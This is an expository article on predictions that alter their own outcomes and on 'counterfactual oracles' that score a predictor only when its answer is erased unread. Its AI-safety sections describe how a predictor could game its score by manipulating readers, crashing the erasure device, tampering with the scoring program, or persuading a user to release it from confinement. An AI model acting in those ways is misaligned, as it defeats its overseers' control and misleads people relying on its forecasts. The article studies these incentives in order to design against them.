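# Predictions made on the assumption that they will not be used

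## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A prediction made on the assumption that it will not be used is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it or acted on it. Many forecasts alter the events they describe. Drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it. Depositors who read that a bank is likely to fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The predictor (a person, a market, a machine or the idealised being of a philosopher's thought experiment) could then truthfully tell its readers either what will happen now that they have heard the forecast or what would have happened if they had not. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a published forecast can be right at all. Work on question-answering AI systems formalised a much newer proposal, which is to ask deliberately for the forecast that would hold if nobody heard it and to reward the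 predictor for giving it.

This phenomenon has several names. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) traces comment on it back to John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence that conduct. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and the philosopher Karl Popper wrote of the "Oedipus effect". A self-defeating prophecy, by contrast, becomes false because it is announced. Recent writers in statistics and machine learning call both kinds of prediction performative.

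King and Mertens criticize self-fulfilling predictions in particular because they produce no error signal. If a computer system marks a district as a future crime hotspot, the police send extra patrols there, the patrols record more crime, and the forecast comes true whether or not the district was unusual beforehand. A published forecast that comes true is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened without it.

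### The reaction function

Let p be the forecast, and let the reaction function g(p) be the expected outcome once the predictor has announced p. If readers ignore the forecast or have no influence on the event, every forecast leads to the same expected outcome, so g is flat. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after it is announced, which means g(p) = p.

A company's profit makes a convenient example. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to what they hear. When the public learns the forecast, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody read any forecast. Its reaction function is

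g(p) = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p = 4.2 + 0.6p.

Suppose the predictor correctly calculates that the company is on course to earn 6, and announces 6. The profit is then 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low by 1.8. Announcing 7.8 instead raises the profit to 8.88, and announcing 8.88 raises it to 9.528. Each correction leaves a gap 0.6 times as large as the one before, so the forecasts approach 10.5, the solution of p = 4.2 + 0.6p. This is the only self-consistent forecast, because a straight line with slope 0.6 crosses the line of perfect forecasts only once.

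So 6 and 10.5 are both correct, as answers to different questions. Publishing no forecast is also different from publishing a forecast of zero, which would lower the profit to 4.2. Publishing a forecast of 3 would leave the profit at 6, but anyone who took that forecast at face value would be badly misinformed.

### The debate over public forecasts

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, doubted that economic forecasts could be right. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), he argued in his 1928 thesis that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast. He thought this problem was specific to social events; forecasting an eclipse, for example, does not affect the moon.

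In reply, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps to himself, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could come true even though it changes the course of events. Their example was the price of a commodity, which depends on the price suppliers expect, which depends on the forecast. Herbert Simon's reply, the same year, dealt with elections. A poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect), and Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a figure that would remain accurate despite either effect.

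In both settings the answer was yes, provided that the outcome stays within fixed limits and the reaction function is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump. To prove this for a single number, we can scale the outcome to lie between 0 and 1. The difference g(p) − p then cannot be negative at p = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and cannot be positive at p = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and there g(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

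This refutes Morgenstern's argument as a proof of impossibility. But it falls well short of a method of forecasting, and the later literature has found problems with each part of it.

If the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a stylised epidemic in which officials impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half then guarantees few infections, and any other forecast guarantees many. The actual probability of many infections therefore jumps from one to zero as the forecast rises past one half, and it never equals the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*,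 found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

A weaker requirement is calibration, which means roughly that forecasts match outcomes on average, including within groups of similar cases. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) lets the predictor randomise and proves that a learning algorithm can then find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if the reaction is discontinuous. But he also proves that these forecasts can be very poor, explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The epidemic example helps show why. If a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 51%, many infections will follow every forecast of 50% and few will follow every forecast of 51%. Over a long run, the average forecast and the average outcome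 will nearly agree, even though no single forecast is useful.

The forecaster also has to know the reaction function. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) argues against Grunberg and Modigliani that finding the self-consistent forecast requires knowing every equation of the model, including how far people will believe the announcement, so such a forecast may exist without anyone ever finding it. In the company example, if the forecast contributed 50% of its value to the profit instead of 60%, the self-consistent forecast would be 8.4, and a predictor that announced 10.5 would see a profit of 9.45. The unread forecast is 6 in both cases. Making it requires knowledge of the company but not of how far readers would believe it, which is one reason to want it.

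Finally, there may be several self-consistent answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's forecast of a bank run for which 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. A predictor that must publish one of these numbers in effect chooses how likely the run is, and the instruction to be accurate gives it no reason to prefer one over another. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards this freedom as the main danger of forecasts that people read, and proposes that the predictor report a set of values determined by a rule fixed in advance.

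### Scoring a forecast that people read

So far the predictor has been assumed willing to report what it knows. Suppose instead that it cares about its pay.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. The rule is proper if the predictor's expected payment is highest when it reports what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Under the quadratic score the predictor names a number p, the outcome turns out to be y, and the predictor loses (p − y)². If it believes that the outcome has mean m and variance v, its expected loss is

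(p − m)² + v.

The predictor can do nothing about v, so it does best by setting p = m.

That last step needs the assumption that the report moves neither m nor v. As Boeken and colleagues point out, an early paper on scoring rules by McCarthy, from 1956, states the assumption outright: neither the forecaster nor the person who pays can influence the event. Once people read the forecast, the mean becomes g(p), the variance becomes some function v(p), and the expected loss is

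(p − g(p))² + v(p).

The predictor can now save money either by matching its forecast to the outcome or by picking a forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict.

In the company example, if the scatter of profits is the same whatever the forecast, v(p) does not affect the comparison, and the predictor still does best with a self-consistent forecast, 10.5. Forecasting 6 would worsen the predictor's score by 1.8² = 3.24.

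When the scatter of outcomes varies with the forecast, the forecast with the lowest expected loss may not even be self-consistent. Suppose forecasts can range from −5 to 5 and the reaction function has two self-consistent values, −2 and 4. For forecasts p below −1, the expected outcome is 2p + 2. The standard deviation of the outcome is 4 when the forecast is 4, 1 when it is −2, and zero when it is −2.5 or lower. The self-consistent forecasts of 4 and −2 then have expected losses of 16 and 1. A forecast of −2.5 is wrong by half a unit, since the outcome will certainly be −3, but its loss is only 0.25, which is lower than that of any forecast close to −2. A predictor minimising its expected loss will therefore announce −2.5 while knowing that the outcome will be −3. Worse, if a single forecast, say 2.5, would trick its readers into making the outcome exactly 2.5, its loss would be zero and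 the predictor would choose it over every other forecast.

This can happen without an artificial choice of scatter, because the scatter of events that either happen or not changes automatically with their probability. An event with probability q has variance q(1 − q), which is largest at one half and zero at certainty, so a predictor of such events gains whenever its forecast pushes them towards certainty. Suppose that the company will pay a dividend with probability 0.3 + 0.5p once the predictor has announced the probability p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.6, with an expected quadratic loss of 0.24. If the predictor instead announces that the dividend is certain, its expected loss falls to 0.2, even though it believes that the company will then pay with a probability of only 0.8.

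With a reaction half as strong, 0.45 + 0.25p, the self-consistent forecast is again 0.6, but the best report is 0.65, at which the true probability is 0.6125. More generally, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows that any best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − g(p) = g′(p) (p − ½),

where g′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The error disappears only if the reaction happens to be flat at that point or the forecast happens to be one half.

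Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule, and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, they construct a reaction function for which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but another report scores higher. The reaction can be weak, in the sense that a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the outcome. They also show that such cases are typical. If the scoring rule is smooth, and a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a distribution that does not concentrate probability on particular functions, then with probability one no forecast short of certainty is both best-scoring and self-consistent. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the error, and they give an upper bound on it that shrinks as the forecast's influence weakens. In their simulations of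 a toy setting with the quadratic score, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

Better scoring rules can partly solve this problem. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design rules under which the best report comes arbitrarily close to a self-consistent forecast, as long as the forecast's influence has a known limit. They also show that no such rules exist for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating a yes-or-no event, and had constructed a simple class of rules that does deter them, in a model that includes audits. Another partial solution is to change the predictor. A predictor that takes the pattern of outcomes as given and fits its forecasts to that pattern, without accounting for its own influence, settles on self-consistent forecasts.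 Oesterheld and colleagues show this, at least approximately, for several kinds of repeated learning and for prediction markets.

Boeken and colleagues instead consider forecasts that are conditional on the decision. In their epidemic example, the forecast affects infections only through the decision about distancing, so "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials decide. Rewarding the forecaster is harder, because the forecast still affects which of the two conditions comes about. Boeken and colleagues prove that the classical scoring rules in general fail here as well.

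For the company, the repairs meant to make predictions self-consistent all lead to a prediction of 10.5 or close to it. None of them rewards the predictor for predicting 6.

### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

A forecast that nobody else reads can also affect the world if the predictor acts on it. The standard case in philosophy is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. She knows all this, and nothing she does now will change what the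 boxes contain.

Her reaction function is flat because she never sees the forecast and so cannot respond to it. The forecast is still worth a million dollars to her. Theories of rational choice differ on whether she should take it into account when she acts.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by their effects. The contents of the closed box are already settled, and whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, so the theory ranks taking both higher.

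Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what they are evidence for. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a person who takes only the closed box gets $990,000 on average, and one who takes both gets $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box.

Updateless decision theory ranks whole policies as the agent would have judged them before receiving any new information, and has the agent follow the best one regardless of what it has learned since. A policy of taking only the closed box leads the predictor to fill it, so this theory also recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, even if the agent has found out what the closed box contains.

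These theories apply to predictors as well as to the people they predict. A predictor that cares about its score chooses which answer to give, and the consequences it expects from each answer depend on how it reasons about its own choice.

The owner of the company wants to know how the business would do without a forecast. She cannot learn this by publishing a forecast and checking it, because publication changes the profit. Paying for accuracy in the usual way doesn't work either, because a predictor that expects to be read will lose money by answering 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke aim to get the forecast that would be right if nobody used it by rewarding the predictor only when a random device has kept its answer from everyone. They call this arrangement a counterfactual oracle.

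## Scoring a predictor only when its answer is destroyed unread

Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early version of the paper he went on to write with O'Rourke, sets out the procedure for a counterfactual oracle:

1. The questioner chooses a quantity F, such as the company's profit next year, and specifies how an automatic system will measure it.
2. The predictor fixes its answer, o, and the system stores it out of sight.
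3. A random device decides whether the erasure event E occurs. The probability of E is low.
4. If E occurs, nobody ever sees o. The automatic scorer waits for the outcome, records the value of F and pays the predictor S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.
5. If E does not occur, the predictor receives zero at once and its episode ends. Only then does the questioner see o.

An episode is the span from one question to its reward, and the design assumes that the predictor cares about nothing beyond the present one. Let I_E equal 1 if E occurs and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

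R = I_E × S(F, o).

Armstrong was concerned with a larger danger than self-fulfilling profit forecasts. He imagines an AI system that could write an argument persuading its user to release it from confinement, and could then obtain the maximal reward. He models this as a cryptography problem in which Alice asks the questions and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees. If an answer gives Eve a secret key, the system gets the maximal reward, so a system rewarded for accuracy without erasure would do better to hide the key in its answer. Erasure removes this motive, because either nobody reads the answer or the system has already received a reward of zero and its episode is over. However, the system also has no motive to leave the key out, and the design does not guarantee that it will never produce a harmful answer by accident.

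Commenters on an online forum had discussed the basic idea in 2012. One suggested giving the predictor a quantum random number generator that would occasionally make it announce that it had no prediction and that its users should run it again the next day. Its forecasts would describe what happens after that announcement. Another objected that the users would ask the same question the next day, so the forecast would still have to account for people reading the next day's forecast. Armstrong therefore requires Alice to wait until the outcome is settled before she asks again.

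### Why the best answer describes the unread world

Let q be the probability of E, and write 𝔼 for an expected value. If the predictor cannot influence E, its expected reward for the answer o is

q × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − q) × 0.

Take the quadratic score, S(F, o) = −(F − o)², and let m and v be the mean and variance of F in the cases where erasure happens. The expected reward becomes

−q × [(o − m)² + v].

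The bracket is the expected loss of a forecaster whose report affects nothing. Nobody reads an erased answer, so 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o. The predictor does best by setting o = m, where m = 𝔼(F | E) is the expected value of F given that the answer goes unread. For the company, m is 6.

The probability q multiplies the whole expression, so it changes the size of every expected reward but not their order. The best answer is the same whether erasure happens once in ten episodes or once in a million. The argument fails only at q = 0, because every answer then earns zero. But the differences between expected rewards shrink with q, which matters when choosing how often to erase. Answering 10.5 instead of 6 lowers the predictor's reward by 4.5² = 20.25 if erasure happens, which comes to about 2 on average when q is one in ten and 0.00002 when it is one in a million.

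The result holds for any strictly proper rule. Armstrong uses a general family of them, built from a smooth, strictly convex function c (one that curves upwards everywhere):

S(F, o) = c(o) + (F − o) c′(o).

The expected score after erasure is c(o) + (m − o) c′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to c at o. Because c is strictly convex, it lies above this tangent everywhere except at o, so the expected score is below c(m) unless o = m.

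With c(o) = o² this formula gives F² − (F − o)², which is the quadratic score plus F². The predictor can't influence F² when its answer goes unread, so the two rules have the same best answer. Their best answers can differ when the predictor chooses which outcome to predict. Suppose Alice asks which of several outcomes is most likely, and how likely it is. The predictor names an outcome and a probability, and F is 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. If three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, naming each one with its correct probability scores 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 on average under the rule that includes F², so the predictor names the most likely outcome, as Alice wanted. Under the plain quadratic score the same answers average −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, so the predictor would name the least likely outcome. The rules differ here because the predictor's choice of outcome determines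 what F stands for, and therefore affects F². Armstrong therefore asks that c be increasing as well as convex when the predictor may choose the outcome.

The scorer can also add up the scores for several questions, so a single random draw can serve a long list of them.

### The order of events

The predictor must fix its answer before it can learn whether E occurs. Any answer that people read scores zero, so if the predictor knows its answer will be read, the scoring rule gives it no reason to say 6 rather than 600. Accuracy improves its score only when the answer goes unread. A predictor that could tell the two cases apart might therefore get perfect scores from the automatic scorer while giving its readers worthless answers, and the scores would not reveal the problem.

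The device could make its draw before the predictor answers if no trace of the result reaches the predictor, but drawing afterwards is safer because there is then no result to leak. The draw must also be hard to predict. If the operators erased answers only on Mondays, for example, a predictor that could identify the day would have no incentive to be accurate on any other day.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a closely related proposal that relies on the same order of events. A person evaluates a random subset of a learning system's decisions, chosen after the system has made them. If the system cannot predict which decisions will be chosen, it cannot behave well in those cases and badly in the rest. Christiano includes a cryptographically secure source of random numbers to check that the method would still work with a very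 capable learner, though he thinks ordinary applications would hardly ever need one.

### When the predictor can influence erasure

Now suppose the predictor can influence E, perhaps because certain answers crash the program that does the erasing. Its quadratic score after erasure is never positive, and it scores zero whenever people read its answer. If the company's profit after erasure has a standard deviation of 1, even the best answer scores −1 on average. The predictor can therefore raise its expected score by preventing erasure.

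This can also ruin the answer. If q is 0.01, answering 6 has an expected reward of −0.01. If answering one billion happened to crash the erasing program, that answer would earn zero, so the predictor would give it instead.

Adding F² to the score reverses the predictor's incentive. The best answer then scores m² on average after erasure, or 36 for the company, so the predictor does best when erasure happens as often as possible. The two rules reward accuracy equivalently but create opposite incentives for tampering with the random device.

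The designer can adjust this motive by paying some baseline b, instead of zero, when people read the answer. Let s be the expected score of the best answer after erasure. The predictor's expected reward is then

q × s + (1 − q) × b,

and each unit of additional probability for E is worth s − b to it. If b = s, the predictor is indifferent to whether erasure happens. For the company under the quadratic score this means b = −1. As long as b is a fixed number and the predictor cannot change q, the baseline adds the same amount to the expected reward of every answer and leaves the best one where it was.

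s depends on how uncertain the predictor is, which the designer seldom knows. For a yes-or-no event with probability r in the unread world, s is −r(1 − r), which lies between −0.25 and 0. With a baseline of −0.25, an accurate predictor never gains by preventing erasure, although it has some reason to cause erasure when the event is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. That seems the better way to err, because extra erasures waste answers, but a predictor that prevents every erasure removes the only cases in which it is rewarded for being right.

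If the baseline is calculated from the forecast itself, so that the predictor scores −o(1 − o) when people read it, a predictor that expects to be read 99% of the time would announce that the event is certain, since this raises its score to zero in nearly every case. Using the predictor's private estimate of its score as the baseline avoids this, but only if the predictor cannot inflate the estimate. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) treats the problem more generally. One aim of the methods it discusses is to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate the event's probability. Another is to make an agent behave as though some event could never happen, much as the counterfactual oracle answers as though nobody could read its answer.

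### The company experiment

Armstrong tested the design on the 26 fictional companies. Their expected profits in this version run from 23 down to −2 in steps of one, and each actual profit varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1. The predictor is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, which forecasts the profit of a randomly chosen company in each episode. After an erasure, the network learns from the difference between its forecast and the actual profit. In all other episodes, the forecast becomes public and affects the profit as before, and the network learns nothing.

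Training reduced the squared error of the unread forecasts, while the error of the public ones never fell below a certain minimum. But the public forecasts were more accurate at the start, because even a random forecast moves the profit closer to the forecast value once people believe it.

Some arithmetic that is not in the paper shows how large these effects should be. A network that forecasts zero for every company misses by the whole profit if nobody reads the forecast, but by only 70% of it if the forecast is public, so its squared error is about half as large in public. Suppose instead that the network has learned each company's expected unread profit, m, exactly. Its unread forecasts are then wrong only because profits vary, which gives a mean squared error of 1 that further learning cannot reduce. If the same forecasts are public, the average profit is 0.7m + 0.6m = 1.3m, so they are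 too low by 0.3m on average. Squaring this gap and averaging over the 26 companies gives 15.0, and the variation in profits adds 0.49. In the later version of the paper, the profits run from 25 down to 0 instead, and the average squared gap is about 19.1.

More training would not lower this minimum, nor should it. A network that learned from the public episodes could reduce its public error to 0.49 by forecasting 1.75m, the self-consistent forecast (10.5 for the company on course to earn 6), but the owner would not learn the figure she asked for.

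The experiment shows that a network can learn what profits will be when its predictions go unread from erased episodes alone, even though profits behave differently when the predictions are public. It does not test the argument about motives, because a small network that turns a company's name into a number has no plans for its readers and would not try to manipulate them under any scoring rule.

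The network also skips the public episodes, whereas the formula for R assigns them a reward of zero. This makes no difference for a predictor that calculates its expected rewards correctly, but it could matter a good deal for a system that learns by trial and error. Zero is the best possible quadratic score, so if erasure happens once in 100 episodes, the other 99 answers get a perfect score, however bad they were. Such a learner would need many erasures before the few informative scores stood out.

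### A version without rewards

Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward at all. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) responds with a version that has none. It uses a sequence predictor, which receives a series of observations and forecasts the next one. Sometimes the forecast goes unread, and a special message, e, enters the record. The predictor must always give its best forecast of the next observation, assuming that the record continues with e. It learns what follows an unread forecast from earlier occasions marked with e.

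This method works only if no information about an erased forecast leaks out. Armstrong requires that, given the record so far and the message e, the next observation has the same probability whichever forecast the predictor made. A system with a causal model of the world can do without the explicit message and choose the forecast that fits best given that erasure happens. The method also requires no choice of baseline, because it uses no reward.

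Armstrong suggests running the predictor both with and without the assumption that its answer will be erased, and using the difference to estimate how manipulative a forecast could be. For the company, the two forecasts would be 6 and 10.5. A large gap is a useful warning, but a gap of zero is weaker evidence of safety. If a company would earn 6 with no published forecast and 2.4 + 0.6p with a published forecast of p, the self-consistent forecast would also be 6. The two forecasts would then agree, even though publishing any other number would change the profit.

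He extends the idea to AI systems that act on the world and do not merely forecast it. Let b now stand for some route by which the designers do not want the system to affect the outcome, such as its influence on a shutdown button, and let â be a default action. The system rates each possible action a by

Σ P(b | â) × 𝔼[S | b, a],

where the sum runs over the possible values of b. In other words, it counts the effects of a on the score S, except that it treats b as if the default action had determined it. An ordinary agent would use P(b | a) instead, and could raise its rating by pressing the button or by blocking it. The formula needs every value of b that is possible under the default action to remain possible under the others. The counterfactual oracle is the special case in which b is people's reading of the forecast and the forecast has no other way to affect the outcome.

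### Erasure as the choice of training cases

In a comment on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such systems, the cryptographer Wei Dai remarked that the proposals were beginning to look like supervised learning built on top of a reward-seeking system. In supervised learning, a system fits its outputs to labels, the correct answers for a set of training cases. Dai wondered why one wouldn't use supervised learning directly.

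*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) then restated the counterfactual oracle in terms of supervised learning. An "erasure" means only that the current case has become a training case. A person or a measuring instrument produces the label, and a simple program computes the distance between the label and the system's answer. Whoever produces the label may see the question, but must not see the answer or be influenced by it in any other way. In all other cases, people use the answer and the system learns nothing from it. Training never stops, so the system can adapt as the world changes, although it may perform badly in the meantime.

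The design is somewhat less strange when seen as a remedy for two ordinary training problems. Developers usually collect labelled data, train a system and then deploy it, and they run into trouble when the data go out of date or contain accidental patterns that do not hold in use. Christiano points out that continuing to train on a random sample of the cases that arise in use is a natural remedy for both problems. He argues that a learner that behaves well on the sampled cases must also behave well on the others, because it cannot tell them apart.

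For forecasts, that guarantee covers the answers but not their accuracy once people have read them. The trained network forecasts 6 in both erased and public episodes, but the company earns 7.8 only in the public ones.

Dai's first draft also made a stronger claim, that the system could not cheat on its score if the only thing to receive its answer during training was a secure program computing a simple distance. The AI researcher Alex Turner objected that the scoring program is a physical system, which the predictor might affect. The program has to receive the answer even if it is erased before anyone reads it. Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller than if people produced the labels after seeing the answers. He later accepted that the problem was real and added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind.

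A system could learn either to make its answer close to the label or to make the scorer compute a small distance. Both aims produce the same behaviour in every training case without tampering, so the designers cannot tell from the scores which one the system has learned. Even a system with the better aim, closeness to the label, might try to change the label to match its answer if it found a way. Dai concluded that the training would have to produce a predictor that disregards any influence it has on the label, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

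## What it means to assume that a prediction goes unused

To ignore the influence of its answer, a predictor has to assume that something else happens to the answer. "Nobody uses this forecast" can describe several situations, and the correct forecast depends on which one the predictor assumes.

### Kinds of disuse

Take again the company that earns 6 when its forecast is destroyed unread. Suppose the 6 is what remains after the owner pays 0.5 for the forecast and 0.3 for a market survey, which she buys whenever she has no forecast to use. The question is always what the company will earn next year.

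| Kind of disuse | What happens | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Never produced | The owner saves the fee and buys the survey | 6.5 |
| Produced and destroyed | She pays for both | 6 |
| Read by nobody who matters | She reads the forecast, skips the survey and tells no investor or customer | 6.3 |
| Read but not acted on | Everyone reads the forecast and behaves as they would have without it | 6 |

A predictor rewarded after erasures learns to answer 6, because somebody has paid for a forecast every time. If the owner is deciding whether to stop buying forecasts, she needs 6.5, which the predictor won't learn from erasures, however many there are. The third row depends on who is counted as affecting the outcome. Investors and customers have the largest effect, but the owner also has one, of 0.3.

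The phrase "not acted on" needs the most care. Suppose investors put money into the company every year, which adds 1 to its profit. If they read the forecast and literally do nothing, the company earns 5. It is safer to name the reaction, for instance "investors put in the usual amount". As *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out, a prediction affects the outcome through the reaction to it, so a forecast that assumes a particular reaction doesn't have to account for its own influence.

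Withholding a forecast can also reveal information. Heitzig includes an empty answer among the possible reports and suggests reading it as a refusal, which serves as an uninformative baseline. But Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of harm by more than a set margin. Anyone who knows this rule and sees that the system has withheld its forecast for a company learns something about the forecast, and might sell the company's shares.

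Finally, one forecast can go unused while another is used instead. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second predictors' answers are erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if Alice turns to the second predictor whenever the first answer is erased, the first predictor's best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), but she wants 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂). If the second predictor answers 6 and she nearly always publishes it, 𝔼(F | E₁) is about 7.8 and 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂) is 6.

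### Conditioning and intervening

Even when everyone agrees on what it means for a prediction to go unused, a predictor can assume this in different ways. Suppose a city office orders a forecast of whether a flood will occur this week. The probability of a flood is 0.02, and reading the forecast doesn't change it. However, the storms that bring floods often cut the power before anyone opens the file, so the forecast goes unread with probability 0.5 if a flood is coming and 0.001 otherwise.

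Let D be the flood and U the event that nobody reads the forecast. Conditioning treats U as news:

P(D | U) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.01 / 0.01098 ≈ 0.91.

Intervening sets U from outside, as if someone had deleted the file on an ordinary day. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

P(D | do(U)) = 0.02.

The deletion has no effect on the weather, and it is not evidence of a storm either.

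If the office scored its predictor only on forecasts that went unread, the predictor would score best by giving a flood probability of 0.91. But people read about 99% of the forecasts, and in those cases the probability of a flood is only 0.01, so the staff would see a figure about 90 times too high.

Fewer accidents in the office would make this worse. If ordinary accidents left only one forecast in 100,000 unread, instead of one in 1,000, P(D | U) would rise to 0.999, because a storm would be almost the only remaining explanation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. A model that knows little about a man and learns that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area might infer that he has gone home to his family, while one that knows he grew up there might infer an earthquake. Conditioning on a later event changes what a predictor believes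 about earlier ones, and a well-informed predictor may infer a more dramatic explanation because it can rule out the ordinary ones.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish conditioning on a fact from conditioning on an observation. Prompting a language model conditions it on an observation. If the prompt states that nobody will ever read the answer, the model predicts the text that usually accompanies such a statement. The statement might be part of a story or a test, or it might be a lie, and the prediction has to account for all of these possibilities.

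Conditioning also fails if people always read the forecasts, because P(U) is then zero and P(D | U) is undefined. Intervening still gives an answer, but it requires a model of what causes what. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to treat its own released answers as interventions, so that supposing the system releases a particular answer may change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. To teach it this, they suggest including small, artificial cases in the training data where a prediction affects its own outcome.

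### The counterfactual proper

A counterfactual in the strict sense keeps everything known about the actual world and changes only whether the prediction is read. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) describes Pearl's three steps for calculating one. The first is to use the evidence to update beliefs about the background conditions. The second is to set the variable in question to its new value, and the third is to work out what would follow under those conditions.

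Suppose that somebody in the city office is reading the flood forecast. This is evidence that the power is on, and it lowers the probability of a flood to 0.01. If she had not opened the file, the probability would still be 0.01, because her reading has no effect on the weather. The three ways of supposing that the forecast goes unread therefore give flood probabilities of 0.91, 0.02 and 0.01.

Heitzig objects to asking for such answers because a person who has read a forecast knows that the premise "nobody reads it" is false. If the outcome depends on what she now believes, the answer describes a situation she is not in. This is a good reason not to take the answer as a forecast of what will happen, but the question can still have a correct answer, since every counterfactual starts from a false premise.

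It is harder to work out what would have happened if nobody had read a prediction once the outcome is known. Suppose that banks of a certain kind fail with probability 0.25 if people read a forecast of failure, and with probability 0.05 if nobody reads it. If people read the forecast for one of these banks and it failed, we would need to work out whether that bank would have failed anyway.

One possibility is that 5% of such banks fail whether or not the forecast is read, another 20% fail only if it is read, and the rest survive. One in five of the banks that fail after a forecast would then have failed without it, so the answer is 0.2. Another possibility is that 25% fail only if the forecast is read, and a different 5% fail only if it is not, because a warning would have led to a rescue. The failure rates are still 25% with the forecast and 5% without it, but the answer is now zero. Mixtures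 of these two possibilities give every value in between.

Erasing forecasts at random, however often, would not establish whether reading a forecast changed what happened to a particular bank, because nobody can observe the same bank both with and without a reader. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains the general result that data about the effects of interventions do not in general determine the answers to counterfactual questions about particular cases.

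The counterfactual oracle therefore estimates an average over erased cases. Despite its name, it does not estimate what would have happened to this company in this year if people had not read the forecast.

### Twin networks

One can also build the assumption into a causal model without interfering with the real forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) does this with a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark a system's decisions and rewards. In the graph of a predictor whose forecast can fulfil itself, one arrow runs from the forecast to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the predictor can increase its reward by changing the world.

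The graph of the counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world, the actual one, where people read the answer, and another where nobody does. The reward depends on the answer and on the state of the second copy. Changing the actual world doesn't affect the reward, so the predictor has no incentive to do so.

This kind of graph is called a twin network. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes building one by duplicating the causal model, then, in the copy, removing the arrows into the variable to be changed and giving that variable its new value. Evidence about the actual world goes into the original model. The two models must be connected for us to learn anything about the unread world from this evidence. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) explains that each variable and its duplicate share the same background influences, which are whatever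 affects them from outside the model. For the company, these include the year's luck.

With such a model, a scorer could mark a forecast that people have read. Suppose the owner publishes a forecast of 6 and the company earns 7.1. Let B be what it would have earned this year if nobody had read the forecast. When the forecast is public, the company earns 0.7B + 0.6p, so

7.1 = 0.7B + 3.6,

which gives B = 5. The scorer compares the forecast with 5 and deducts 1 under the quadratic rule. Nobody has had to destroy an answer, and every published forecast earns a score, not just one in a hundred.

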